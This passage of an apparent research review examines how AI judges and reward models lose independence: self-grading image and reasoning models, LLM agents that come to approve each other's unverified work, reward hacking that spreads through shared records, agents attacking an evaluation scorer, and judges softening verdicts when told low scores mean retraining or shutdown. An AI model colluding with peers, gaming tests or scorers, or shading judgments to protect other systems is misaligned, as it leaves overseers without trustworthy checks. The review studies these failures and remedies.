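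Human feedback on a policy's outputs can resemble any of these cases. If the people giving feedback have settled views and understand each answer, the outputs only reveal what they already think. If an answer can mislead them, the policy's choice of answer also affects their verdict. A judge retrained on its own verdicts is even less constrained, because no fact outside the loop determines what it becomes.

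The agents in this theory know how the learning process works and plan for the reward function they will end up with. Ordinary training of a language model only raises its scores under the current judge, so the policy usually has no incentive to steer how the judge changes. It may still do so as a side effect of earning higher scores now.

A frozen judge is the simplest kind of uninfluenceable judge, because nothing the policy does can change it. It can still be wrong from the start, so uninfluenceability protects a judge's standards without making them good. It is also hard to maintain, because developers update judges to correct their mistakes, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. One solution is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever people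 will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead whatever people would have written had they never switched it on.

### An image generator that grades itself

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, distinguished between a model exploiting a fixed judge and the judge itself changing. They used Scale-RAE, a model with about 3.9 billion parameters that can grade its own work because it can both produce and interpret images. The judge is the model's language component, which reads the image in the model's compressed internal form. The score measures how strongly the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce images with higher scores.

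The experiment had a 2×2 design. The judge ran either on the weights that training was changing (shared) or on the original weights (frozen). Its score measured either how well the image matched the prompt or, as a control, how well the model could remove noise added to the image. All four versions trained the same parts of the model, so the shared and frozen versions differed only in which weights the judge used. Chen and Pan ran each version with five random seeds, for 2,000 steps of 12 images each.

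Three other models that estimate human preferences, none of which supplied any reward, tested whether the images had really improved. Two standard benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, measured whether the images matched their prompts. The original model scored 49.5 out of 100 on GenEval.

| What the judge scored | Judge's weights | Change in GenEval, points | Variety of images (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
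| Match with prompt | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Match with prompt | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.61 |
| Noise removal | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

With the frozen prompt judge, all five runs ended with a higher score from the model's own judge and a lower score from the panel. The judge had not changed, so the policy was exploiting it. The images were coherent but showed slightly the wrong thing. In one, a cat faced the viewer instead of looking out of a window, and in another a white truck had become a van. The policy had not collapsed into repeating one image, and its images were not strange by the original model's standards.

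Three raters also compared pairs of images for 100 prompts without knowing which model made each image. Excluding ties, they judged the original model's image more faithful to the prompt 68% of the time against the frozen-judge version and 74% against the shared-judge version. They had no clear preference on rendering quality.

The extra loss of 1.8 GenEval points with shared weights is too small to prove that the judge itself had deteriorated, because the original model's score has a standard error of about 1.35 points. Two other measurements are better evidence. Chen and Pan subtracted the change in the panel's score from the change in the judge's score, measuring each in standard deviations of the original model's scores. The gap was 4.85 to 6.51 in the five shared runs and 1.93 to 2.99 in the five frozen ones. If sharing made no difference, the shared runs would have the five largest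 gaps only once in 252 times.

They also built a fixed probe before training, with 300 prompts that each had one image that fitted and one that did not. The original judge ranked a fitting image above an unfitting one with probability 0.812. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge fell to a median of 0.630, where guessing would give 0.5. The shared judge declined in all five runs, most sharply on images that narrowly missed the prompt. In separate runs where the judge's weights followed the policy's only gradually, the probability fell by 0.12 instead of 0.18.

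Nothing in this training pushed the judge to be generous. The procedure treated each score as a fixed number and changed the model only to make high-scoring images more likely. The judge changed because it shared some of the model's weights. This is the clearest answer to the objection that a judge without interests cannot be captured. However, a fall in ranking accuracy does not necessarily mean the judge became lenient, because a judge that scored at random would also do badly on the probe. Chen and Pan do not report how many unfitting images the judge would have accepted before and after training.

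The paper uses "self-verifier capture" for any case in which the model's own score rises while the panel's falls, including cases where the judge is frozen. Regulatory capture is narrower, since the term wouldn't apply to an inspector whose standards had never changed, no matter how good firms had become at passing the inspection.

The frozen judge also became a poor guide to the policy's new images. The correlation between its rankings of the policy's images and the panel's fell from 0.76 at the start of training to 0.18 by the end, even though the judge still ranked the old probe images exactly as before.

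Chen and Pan then tried refreshing the judge. They trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps each. Between rounds, they had the judge label the policy's current images, retrained it on those labels, and froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered to 0.50 after the first refresh, but the recoveries shrank, reaching only 0.19 after the fourth, and agreement fell again within every round. This is close to a direct test of premises 2 and 3 together, although it used only three seeds. Without a matching run on outside labels, we can't tell how much of the decline came from the judge's own labels and how much from the policy having moved so far.

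A second image generator, Show-o2, also got worse when it trained on its own judgment, losing 3.6 points on GenEval, but Chen and Pan ran the full four-way comparison only on Scale-RAE. (Their repair locks the judge's weights and adds occasional scores from the panel.)

### Confident mistakes in reasoning

A similar loop can form when a language model rewards its own reasoning. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan et al., 2025), an ICML 2026 paper, examines several ways of doing this. In one of them, self-consistency, the policy answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose the right answer is 42, but 12 of 16 attempts give 41, three give 42 and one gives something else. Each of the 12 wrong answers earns a reward of 1, while the three right answers earn nothing. Training makes 41 more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.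 The voting rule stays the same, but all the votes come from the policy, so any change in the policy also changes the judge.

Tan and colleagues track the loop with three measures:

- Reward noise is the average distance between the reward given and the correct reward, (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ*| over G attempts. In the example, 15 of the 16 rewards are wrong, so the noise is about 0.94.
- Coupling is 1 − (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − r̃ᵢ|, where r̃ᵢ is the reward that the policy's own attempts alone would produce. Under self-consistency the two rewards are identical and coupling is always 1.
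- Skew is the amount of reward wrongly withheld divided by the amount wrongly given, minus the ratio expected if errors struck right and wrong answers equally often. A negative value means that the errors lean toward rewarding wrong answers.

To see what each does, they corrupted the correct rewards for 375,000 arithmetic problems in controlled ways. More noise lowered the policy's final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. At the same level of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Coupling reinforced the answers the policy already favored, which helped when the most common answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. In ordinary self-rewarded training, noise increased over time and shifted toward rewarding wrong answers, as expected from the argument's conclusion.

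The effect on the policy varied widely. The table shows the average percentage of correct attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of competition mathematics problems and by a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic.

| Source of reward | Competition mathematics | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 41.5 |
| The model grades its own answers | 13.4 | 48.3 |
| Self-consistency | 33.0 | 57.4 |
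| RLER | 37.5 | 69.2 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 93.2 |

The larger model's accuracy in mathematics fell by almost half when it graded its own answers. But accuracy rose in three of the five combinations of model and training data that Tan and colleagues report, and fell in only two. A closed loop can therefore do some good while its errors accumulate. The harm appears in the answers the policy stops trying. Before training, the arithmetic model found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 89% of problems. After self-consistency training, it did so on only 60%, even though its average attempt had improved. Training with an answer key instead raised the figure to 96%.

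The standard form of their remedy, RLER, trains two copies of the model on different questions and pools the copies' answers, so that when one is confidently wrong, the other can disagree. When agreement is weak, answers outside the majority earn partial credit, and fewer of the majority's answers go into training. In mathematics this came within 1.4 points of the answer key. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, it remained 24 points behind. Pooling weakened the loop, but mistakes both copies made could still earn rewards.

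### Updates that make a judge stricter

An update can also make a judge stricter, as it did when Zhao and colleagues retrained judges on empty openers labelled NO. The new data contained an exploit that a policy had found, as the data for a lenient update might, but the labels penalised it. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. If the labels are correct, a policy's search for the judge's errors produces the examples needed to correct those errors.

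Tan and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with self-consistency and used the answer key to cancel a random share of the rewards that went to wrong answers. Final accuracy was 57.6% with no correction, 66.6% when they cancelled 10% of these false rewards, 83.1% when they cancelled 50%, and 96.0% when they cancelled all of them. When they instead restored every reward wrongly withheld from a right answer and cancelled none, accuracy reached only 74.8%. A random check of one answer in ten would catch about a tenth of the false rewards, so even a little outside evidence could help considerably where an answer key exists.

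Outside labels don't correct a judge permanently. Wang and colleagues describe work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining reward models with fresh human feedback slowed the decline in true quality, but each round helped less than the one before.

Premise 3 is also too simple, because some judges have improved without any outside labels. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a policy and a verifier (a judge of whether an answer is correct) trained together, with the majority answer treated as correct. The verifier was poor at first but improved during training. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rewards stayed more than 90% accurate. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a fixed verifier held the policy back as the policy improved, while updating both together made the rewards more accurate, again without labels.

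These results make sense if the majority answer is right more often than the verifier is. The majority's labels then contain information that the verifier lacks, even though they come from inside the loop. That information comes from what the model learned before this training, and it does not help on questions where most attempts are wrong. Training also makes a policy's answers more alike, which leaves fewer dissenting answers to compare. When *JURY-RL* (2026) tested the model's own certainty as the reward, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose at first and then collapsed as the model reinforced agreement on wrong answers. Majority voting was noisy in the same tests but did not collapse.

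A more accurate premise 3 would be that the labels used in the update carry no information about correctness beyond what the judge's scores contain. An outside anchor is the most dependable way to add such information, but a better-informed signal from inside the loop can also add it for a while.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a system that comes close to meeting the revised premise. The system extended the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues by having the model also compare its own gradings and train on the ones it preferred. After one round, the model preferred the grading with the higher score almost every time. After two rounds, the average score on validation prompts had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, and the judge was giving many scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it had been instructed to give whole numbers. The average doesn't show how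 many of the answers deserved their scores. But a preference for higher scores raises grades whether or not the answers are better, and that part of the training used no labels from outside the model that could have lowered them again.

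## When judge and judged both gain from approval

In some systems, both the judge and the system it is judging receive more reward when the judge approves. If the two settle into mutual approval because it rewards them both, they are colluding. A judge can also become lenient without this incentive. Chen and Pan's image judge deteriorated although nothing in its training rewarded it for approving.

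### Drift, attack and collusion

In collusion, the judge and the judged both gain from approval. Leniency drift needs no reward for the judge, and in an attack on a scorer, only the judged side gains. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agents were trying to make the evaluation's scorer pass tasks that nobody could solve. The agents worked together, so they may have colluded with each other, but what they did to the scorer was an attack because the scorer gained nothing.

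Collusion in this sense requires neither intent nor communication. If two agents each learn separately that approval is rewarded, they will end up approving each other's work without planning to. Cahyono (2026) notes in *Sticky Collusion* that pricing programs that learn by trial and error can hold prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *COLOSSEUM*. They count a group of agents as colluding only if it coordinates and leaves the whole system worse off, by at least a set amount, than normal operation would. They measure what agents do separately from what agents write to each other, and the two often don't match. Some agents planned in text to collude and then chose harmless actions, which the team calls "collusion on paper", so an incriminating message is weak evidence by itself. Their definition also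 excludes two agents who approve each other's correct work, unless the loss of a working check counts as harm.

### The peer-verification game

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game to study this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, and Luo and colleagues describe it in detail. Two language-model agents play ten episodes together and remember all of them. Each episode goes like this:

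1. Each agent uses software tools to solve its own task, such as analysing a piece of code, and keeps a log of every tool call.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, each at most 200 characters long.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule permits acceptance only if the other agent's complete log has arrived.
4. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other's answer was in fact correct, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own answer does. It learns which verdicts were wrong and writes itself a private note for later episodes.

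Five rounds have room for only about 1,000 characters, but a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. The complete log never arrives, so the rule permits only rejection. Yet in 93.6% of runs across ten models, the agents came to accept each other's work without the complete log.

The agents start out following the rule. When an agent rejects a correct answer from the other agent, it gets feedback that the verdict was wrong. After a few such episodes, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted. In the original study's runs, 98 of 100 agents built on the model Qwen3.6 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8% of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

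It is debatable whether this is collusion. The agents were told to maximise their points while obeying the rule, and the two aims conflict. Cahyono calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow, but the operator still loses the check. When Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, including a version in which agents could send their logs, the agents rejected only 25% of the defective work they reviewed.

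### Why accurate feedback teaches blind acceptance

Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p, and the reviewing agent has no evidence about this particular piece of work. Accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. In Luo and colleagues' runs p was about 0.87, so blind acceptance earned 8.7 points per verdict and obedience earned 1.3. The operator's own scoring therefore rewards the reviewer for staying silent, whereas in the three-tier model of regulation the firm has to pay the agency to do so.

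An obvious repair is to punish the acceptance of bad work more heavily. Let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong one cost 1, and add a further penalty λ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. The average rewards are then

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Acceptance still pays more if 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ), so the penalty works only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

| How often the other agent is right | Penalty needed, where a right verdict earns 1 |
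|---|---|
| 60% | more than 1 |
| 87% | more than about 11 |
| 95% | more than 36 |
| 99% | more than 196 |

A penalty of 12 would be enough for these agents but far too small once they were right 95% of the time, so the operator would have to keep estimating p and raising the penalty to match. A very large penalty also makes training noisy, because a few rare mistakes then dominate the reward.

The incentive to accept work blindly thus grows with competence, but actual models follow it only loosely. On one set of ten task sequences, the five most accurate models each solved at least 88.5% of their tasks, and their pairs accepted each other's work blindly in 68% to 83% of episodes. For the other five models, the rate ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Every model was right far more than half the time, so blind acceptance had the higher expected reward for all ten,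 but Gemma mostly did not choose it.

### Paying for evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues' training method, also called PROVE, makes the reward for a verdict depend on whether the evidence arrived:

| What reached the reviewer | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, and the work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, and the work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

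The bottom row does not contain p, so without a log, rejection is the better choice however reliable the other agent is. A correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without one, so an agent that could obtain the log does not gain by rejecting everything. A simple program, not a language model, checks whether the log arrived by searching the messages for its text.

The team trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. During training, the agents still saw the original points and were still told that their rejections were wrong, and only the signal that updated their parameters was different. The team also rewarded messages and private notes according to the verdicts they led to, and rewarded each agent for solving its own task. After four rounds of updates, a version trained without this last reward solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the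 full method.

On task sequences not used in training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without a log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved their own tasks about as often as before (86.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% before). Even when paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without a log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when neither agent had the training. When trained agents were told that a rejection was wrong, they still wrote notes loosening the rule 32% of the time, down from 78%, but they seldom acted on those notes.

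The improvement was smaller when the game allowed agents to send whole logs. Acceptances without a complete log fell from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts. The 33.0% overstates the remaining problem, because in nearly two-thirds of those cases the reviewer had received the full log in a slightly different format or at least 90% of it. Once they had a complete log, trained and untrained agents accepted at almost the same rate, about 92%.

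PROVE requires a rule that names the evidence, such as "Approve the code only after the tests pass", and a program that can check whether that evidence arrived. It does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess. Agents that obey the rule also reject correct answers when the evidence cannot get through. With the message limit in place, the trained agents rejected almost everything, including the large majority of correct answers.

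### Whether collusion outlasts its reward

Cahyono took pairs of agents that were already colluding and changed one thing at a time. The pairs played a smaller version of the same game, checking Python functions and exchanging two rounds of messages. Cahyono saved each pair's history at the second episode in which both agents accepted, collected 15 histories for each of three models, and resumed every history under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

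| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reward continues) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, with a notice to both agents | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
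| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour. It then mostly survived the reward's removal.

The penalty result is the most surprising, because the penalty applied to every acceptance without a log, whether or not the work was correct. Accepting correct work earned 10 − 10 = 0 points, the same as rejecting it, and accepting wrong work lost 10 points, while rejecting it earned 10. Rejecting was therefore always at least as good as accepting, but collusion hardly fell in two of the models. The agents had only four episodes to adjust and saw only a lower total, so they may not have connected the loss to their verdicts. A message that named the violation reduced collusion far more than the penalty did in GPT-6-Luna, but had much less effect on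 the other two models.

The best evidence about the kind of collusion came from replacing one agent. With the reward stopped, the newcomer rejected the remaining agent's unverified work every time, but the remaining agent still accepted the newcomer's in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, for the three models in the order of the table. This is hard to explain as an exchange of approvals. It looks more like a habit that each of the original agents had learned separately. Most pairs (36 of 45) also began colluding without any explicit agreement in their messages, which supports this reading.

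Replacing one agent mostly failed to stop collusion while the reward continued. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs with one original member, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run either way. When the new agent came from a different model family, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

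Deleting only the record of past messages from the agents' memory ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% of episodes in Gemini, and left it at 100% in DeepSeek. Deleting only the private notes changed little in any of them, so the notes that preceded the first blind acceptances did not keep the collusion going.

The most effective remedy short of a full wipe was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs and gave them faulty work to review. Agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They could still judge the work, and they used the evidence once they had it. These rates of persistence may be somewhat high for collusion in general, because Cahyono kept only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes.

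### Cheating that spreads among the judged

One mistaken approval can also change the behaviour of everyone who sees it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents were instructed not to cheat on the tests and to report any problem they could not solve. In most experiments, an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

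When working alone, 7% of agents based on gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even with identical code in the record, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Copying probably remained common because the record also showed agents a method that worked.

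In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer neither colluded nor drifted, but its strictness did not stop cheating from spreading among the agents it judged.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed each agent the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Warnings from planted honest agents reduced that 30% to 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In teams, a warning worked well if it came before the check had accepted a cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated if it came afterwards.

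Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid notes that an earlier study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. That study is also closer to training, because its first cheaters learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Other agents then picked up the habit from their code, shared memory and written plans.

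### Judges who know what a low score will do

A judge might also grade more leniently out of something like sympathy, even with no reward of its own at stake. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested for this by keeping the same 1,520 responses and changing only the judge's instructions. Three language models labelled every response safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One condition mentioned no consequences. The other three stated, respectively, that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently withdrawn, and that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

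The largest shift reported on the safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge assessing subtly harmful answers. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe when no consequences were mentioned and 23.3% when told that high scores led to wider deployment, a drop of 9.8 points. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in the judge's written reasoning for any of 4,560 judgments, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the shift.

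The average effect was only about 3 points, and it depended on the source of the questions. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, 30 of 36 comparisons moved toward leniency and 3 toward strictness. On another, WildGuard, 16 moved toward leniency, 13 toward strictness, and 7 did not move. Some of the leniency was an improvement, since the Qwen judge wrongly labelled 10.0% of good HarmBench answers unsafe in the neutral condition and 7.3% in each of the other conditions.

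A lenient verdict would help the judged model in all three conditions with consequences, so the results cannot separate favouritism from a general reaction to extra text about a high-stakes evaluation. A sentence of similar length that mentioned no consequences would have been a useful control. A replication study, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found that grading models tilted their scores when a low one meant shutdown for another AI system, and by about as much when it meant dismissal for a human employee. This counts against the idea of a special loyalty among AI systems.

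### From agents with memories to judges with trained parameters

Most of these agents adapted through their memory or instructions, with their parameters fixed, and they were peers doing the same kind of work. A reward model in training has no memory of past episodes, and the policy never judges it in return.

The arithmetic of blind acceptance still applies to any judge rewarded for agreeing with the outcome, because it concerns a single verdict and does not require the other side to reciprocate. Suppose a policy is right 87% of the time and the judge cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. If the judge accepts everything, it is 87% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 100% and a judge–truth gap of 13 points. If the policy improves to 95%, the same judge becomes 95% accurate and its gap shrinks to 5 points, although it still catches no errors.

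The same pressure can make a judge too strict. *RL Tango* (2025) describes training a judge alongside a policy that still got most problems wrong. Most of the judge's training labels were therefore negative, which pushed it toward rejecting everything and left the policy with poor feedback. Training a judge on equal numbers of right and wrong answers sets p to one half and removes the advantage of giving every answer the same verdict, but developers must know which answers are right to do this.

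The limiting case of a shared reward is a single model, with one set of parameters, that is both judge and judged. Such a model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving them more easily. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on its own yes-or-no judgments of whether its responses met each requirement in a prompt. Without safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a program can mark, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The team attributes this drop to the judge approving almost everything.

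Rewarding the judge for accuracy does not fully solve the problem if the policy shares in that reward. *V1* (2026) warns of a loop in joint training on programming problems. When the judge earns reward for correctly scoring pairs of wrong solutions, the model can make the judge accurate by producing empty solutions, which are useless but very easy to recognise as wrong. *V1* avoids this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution and by using real test cases to decide which solutions are correct.

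An ordinary reward model fitted to human comparisons is less exposed to this risk. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so fitting does not push scores up overall. The model can still drift towards overrating particular kinds of answer, but that would not be collusion.

Vaid's results carry over least directly to reinforcement learning. The agents copied even rejected cheats because they could read them in a shared record, but in reinforcement learning a strict judge should suppress a cheat by giving it a low score. An accepted cheat would still spread, through the parameter update. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would cause lasting misbehaviour.

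It is also unclear how long collusion would last in trained parameters. Wiping the agents' memory ended their collusion at once. The nearest equivalent for a trained judge is to restore an earlier version, which also discards whatever it has learned since. Replacing the policy might work better than replacing an agent did. Cahyono points out that pricing programs whose collusion lies in learned parameters stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the rival it trained with. But the restraint that PROVE trained into its agents' parameters held up against an unfamiliar partner. None of these studies trains a judge and a separate policy on a reward that rises with approval and then gives that judge a new policy to assess.

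## Who chooses, rewards and shares parameters with the judge

The first condition for an independent judge is that the party being judged does not choose the judge, set its reward or share its parameters. Human institutions routinely break the first two parts of this condition. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. Their field experiment in India changed that arrangement for some factories and kept it for others.

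### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, but it hardly reads the audits because it assumes they are inaccurate. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

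Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, they changed four things:

1. The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges that never audit this class of plant returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
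4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 93% of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it (between 75% and 100% of the limit). The colleges found 59% of readings above the limit and only 19% just below it. This suggests that auditors were making numbers up, because if plants had been controlling their pollution to stay barely legal, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

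The results for all pollutants, calculated from the team's regression estimates, translate directly into the judge–truth gap:

| Share of readings within the limit | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned |
|---|---|---|
| According to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If the colleges' readings are accurate, auditors hired by the plants had a false-positive rate of at least 65%, and assigned auditors had a rate of at least 14%. The true rates are higher if auditors also failed some readings that were within the limit. False reporting didn't stop entirely, since assigned auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

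The result holds within individual audit firms, so it does not come from better auditors joining the new scheme. Nine firms worked under both arrangements in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant they had been assigned than at one that had hired them. A stricter comparison, which also used the colleges' readings, found a difference in the same direction but was less certain (p = 0.12) because it relied on far fewer measurements.

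Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. More truthful audits changed what plants did mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty, which fits how the regulator acted. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, and in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. The estimated reduction is somewhat fragile because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise it. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

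The experiment tested the four changes as one package because the sample was too small to try each alone. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and report as before, and an auditor whom the plant can dismiss still gains from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. One clue about the effect of pay for accuracy is that when it began, reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no such jump elsewhere. But the timing was not random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

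The experiment doesn't show that taking the choice of auditor away from the plant would have been enough alone. Two of the four changes, the repeat measurements and the pay for accuracy, supplied evidence that neither the plant nor the auditor controlled. The results also cover only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Other judges with customers

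Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the companies that issue debt pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds. The surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, differences between agencies can't explain that result.

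Competition can make the problem worse when the customer wants leniency. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Stations with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

The evidence is more mixed when the reward is a future job. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners were more generous to the law firms they later joined. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found no general sign that the prospect of private work made lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission go easier on the companies they pursued. If anything, that prospect was associated with tougher enforcement. Kempf similarly found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate rating analysts.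 These results are compatible if the effect depends on which quality the future employer rewards. A defence firm may want a lawyer who has shown skill at winning cases, while a firm that files patents gains directly from an easy examiner.

### Pay, appointment and kinship in training

Each part of the condition has a counterpart in training. A judge's pay corresponds to its training objective, and its appointment corresponds to how developers choose which version of the judge to use. Shared parameters resemble kinship, but they tie the judge and the policy together more closely than kinship does, as the decline of Chen and Pan's image judge showed. The revolving door has no real counterpart, since a judge gains nothing from what happens to it after training.

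In one respect, this makes the condition much easier to satisfy than in regulation. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress has to outbid a firm for the agency's loyalty, whereas a developer writes the judge's objective, and the judge cannot benefit from a side payment. The problem that occupies much of the economic literature therefore does not arise.

But a developer who wants to reward a judge for being right needs to know which answers are right. If the developer uses the policy's majority vote to determine that, the policy is again helping to set the judge's reward.

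A policy's developer usually chooses its judge and wants the policy to look good. Suppose a policy gets 60% of answers right, and two newly retrained judges pass 64% and 84% of its answers. A developer who keeps whichever judge makes the training curve look better will keep the more lenient one. Over many updates, this would select for leniency even if every judge had been trained to be accurate. It is safer to compare the judges on correctly labelled examples and choose one before seeing how it affects the policy's score.

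Separate parameters also cost more money because two large models need more memory than one. Some developers therefore drop this part of the condition and share parameters on purpose.

### One model as player and referee

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, trained a single language model to write answers and to grade them. Like Yuan and colleagues, they wanted the judge to improve along with the policy. Their training mixes three kinds of task:

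- On mathematics and coding problems, a fixed rule checks the model's answer.
- On comparison tasks, the model scores several existing answers, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches one already recorded by people or by other AI systems.
- On open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers, scores all eight itself, and trains on those scores.

The reward for ranking is Kendall's τ. For N answers,

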